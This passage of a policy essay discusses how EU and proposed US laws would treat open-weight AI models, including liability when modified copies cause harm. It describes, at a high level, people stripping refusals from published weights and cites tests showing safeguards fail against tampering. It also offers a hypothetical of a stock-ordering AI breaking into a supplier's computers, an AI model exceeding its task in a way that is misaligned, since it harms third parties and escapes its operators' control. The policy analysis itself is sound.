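Unlike these rules, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for people who are harmed. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it is liable as if they had made it. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects risk, not on how much computing power it used, so removing refusals could well count. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business. A hobbyist who gives Heron-Cook away would normally not be liable, while a company that sold a product built on it could be liable for the harm that product caused.

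### The dispute over Chinese models in July 2026

In the United States, the debate began with models' country of origin. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could sanction them if they were, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*. By then, people in Washington were openly discussing a ban on Chinese models, most of which have public weights. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned the government about the risks of strong Chinese open models.

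Three days later, 25 companies and organisations published a letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, co-wrote. Most of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let a hospital or a small company use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation, the technique behind Zephyr, as normal practice, and calls for narrower laws against unlawfully copying closed models.

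The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that defenders also need capable models, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This approach is reasonable for a hosted model, since the company can fix a problem once somebody demonstrates it, but it is a weak answer for published weights, which nobody can recall.

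Many of the signatories, including Nvidia and Hugging Face, would gain from the policy they recommend. The model developers on the list already publish weights, according to Tom's Hardware. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, also signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune (2026).

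Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said that it also opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Masnick is right that a restriction can amount to a ban without being called one. For instance, a rule that a developer must be able to recall every copy would make open weights illegal in practice, while a rule that the developer must test a retrained copy before release would not. The letter and the talk of a ban on Chinese models do little to distinguish between these two kinds of rule.

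### How the federal bills would treat published weights

By early December, three proposals for regulating the most advanced models were before Congress or in draft. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

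The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights most explicitly, at least in the version that went to House committees on 23 July. In that version, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. The bill also lists releasing the weights of a previously hosted-only model as an example of a "substantial modification", if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that hosted a model for two weeks before publishing it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, couldn't simply rely on its assessment of the hosted service.

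The bill would also limit one version of the marginal-risk argument. When assessing catastrophic risk, a developer could ignore information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's open-weight model. Developers could therefore not use this exclusion to justify each release by pointing to the previous one. They might still be able to make that argument under another clause, which counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available".

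Most people who modify models would have no duties under the July bill. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, about 37 times Heron's total. Its main duties fall on developers that took in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. It isn't entirely clear whether a rich company that retrained someone else's frontier model would count as having trained it. Hugging Face almost certainly doesn't meet the spending test today, but after the sale it would be part of Nvidia, and the bill combines affiliated companies' figures.

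The campaign group ARI objected that the July version left the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer and immediately overrode some state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version addresses both objections but still has no binding federal safety standards. Another bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would take the EU's approach to openness by requiring developers to disclose information about training data while exempting fully open-source models, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026).

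Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The government already does something similar informally. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly only after officials agreed, according to the Center for American Progress. A regulator could withdraw a mistaken approval of a hosted model but could not recall weights once they were published, so it would have good reason to demand more evidence from open-weight developers, such as a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

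Approval would work less well after release. Requiring it for every retrained copy would bring the regulator thousands of applications for harmless models such as cooking assistants, but exempting retrained copies would let someone retrain an approved model to do what the regulator had feared. A Chinese developer could also publish a model without seeking approval, and American officials could then do little except pressure the platforms and cloud companies that offer it.

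The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strictest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Its sponsors' outline, published on 19 November, also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would take 18 months. Those measures wouldn't affect any open-weight model released so far until mid-2028 at the earliest.

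### Liability for what a model does

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. How this would work for open weights depends on the case. Suppose Heron were advanced enough for the law to cover it:

- A shop uses the original Heron to order stock, and the model breaks into a supplier's computers to find a better price. Nobody wanted this, and nobody had changed the model, so Heron's developer would be the obvious party to pay.
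- A criminal removes Heron's refusals and tells it to attack a hospital. The model does what its user intended, so a rule about unintended actions fits badly. The criminal is responsible, if anyone can find him.
- The shop uses a version that a third company retrained on sales conversations, which weakened its refusals by accident. This version breaks into the supplier's computers. The developer built the hacking ability, the third company weakened the safeguard, and the shop connected the model to the internet.

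The third case is the hard one and is probably common, since Cao and colleagues found that harmless retraining often weakens refusals. Who is responsible depends on whether a retrained copy is still the developer's model.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have treated a copy retrained with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations as a derivative of the original, and required the original developer to take reasonable care that such derivatives didn't create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The EU's guideline also uses computing power to decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility, but a European provider of an ordinary open model has no comparable duty of care for small modifications. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting,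 as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's definition of deploying a model, like the FRONTIER Act's, includes making it available for modification and copying.

The best argument for putting duties on the original developer is that only the developer can filter the pre-training data, test what a retrained model could do, or decide not to release the weights. The people who modify the model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage. If only they are liable, the victim often gets nothing, and the developer has little financial reason to make safeguards last.

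However, a developer can't do what the law would require. Even the specially protected models in *TamperBench* failed to resist tampering. Nor can an open-weight developer limit its liability by monitoring or banning users. If it had to pay for every harm caused by any modified copy, its potential losses would be unlimited, and no insurer could price them. Meta might take that risk, but a nonprofit such as Ai2 probably could not. Users would turn to models from countries without such a rule.

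This objection is very strong against liability for whatever happens to a model after release, but much weaker against a duty to act carefully beforehand. A developer can't stop people from retraining its model, but it knows that they will, and OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that a developer can estimate the result by testing. If a developer skips that test, or finds that cheap retraining produces a serious weapon and publishes the weights anyway, it is fair to hold the developer responsible for that decision. Someone who deliberately removes a capable model's refusals and offers the result to everyone has also made a decision, and whether they answer for it shouldn't depend on how much their training run cost.
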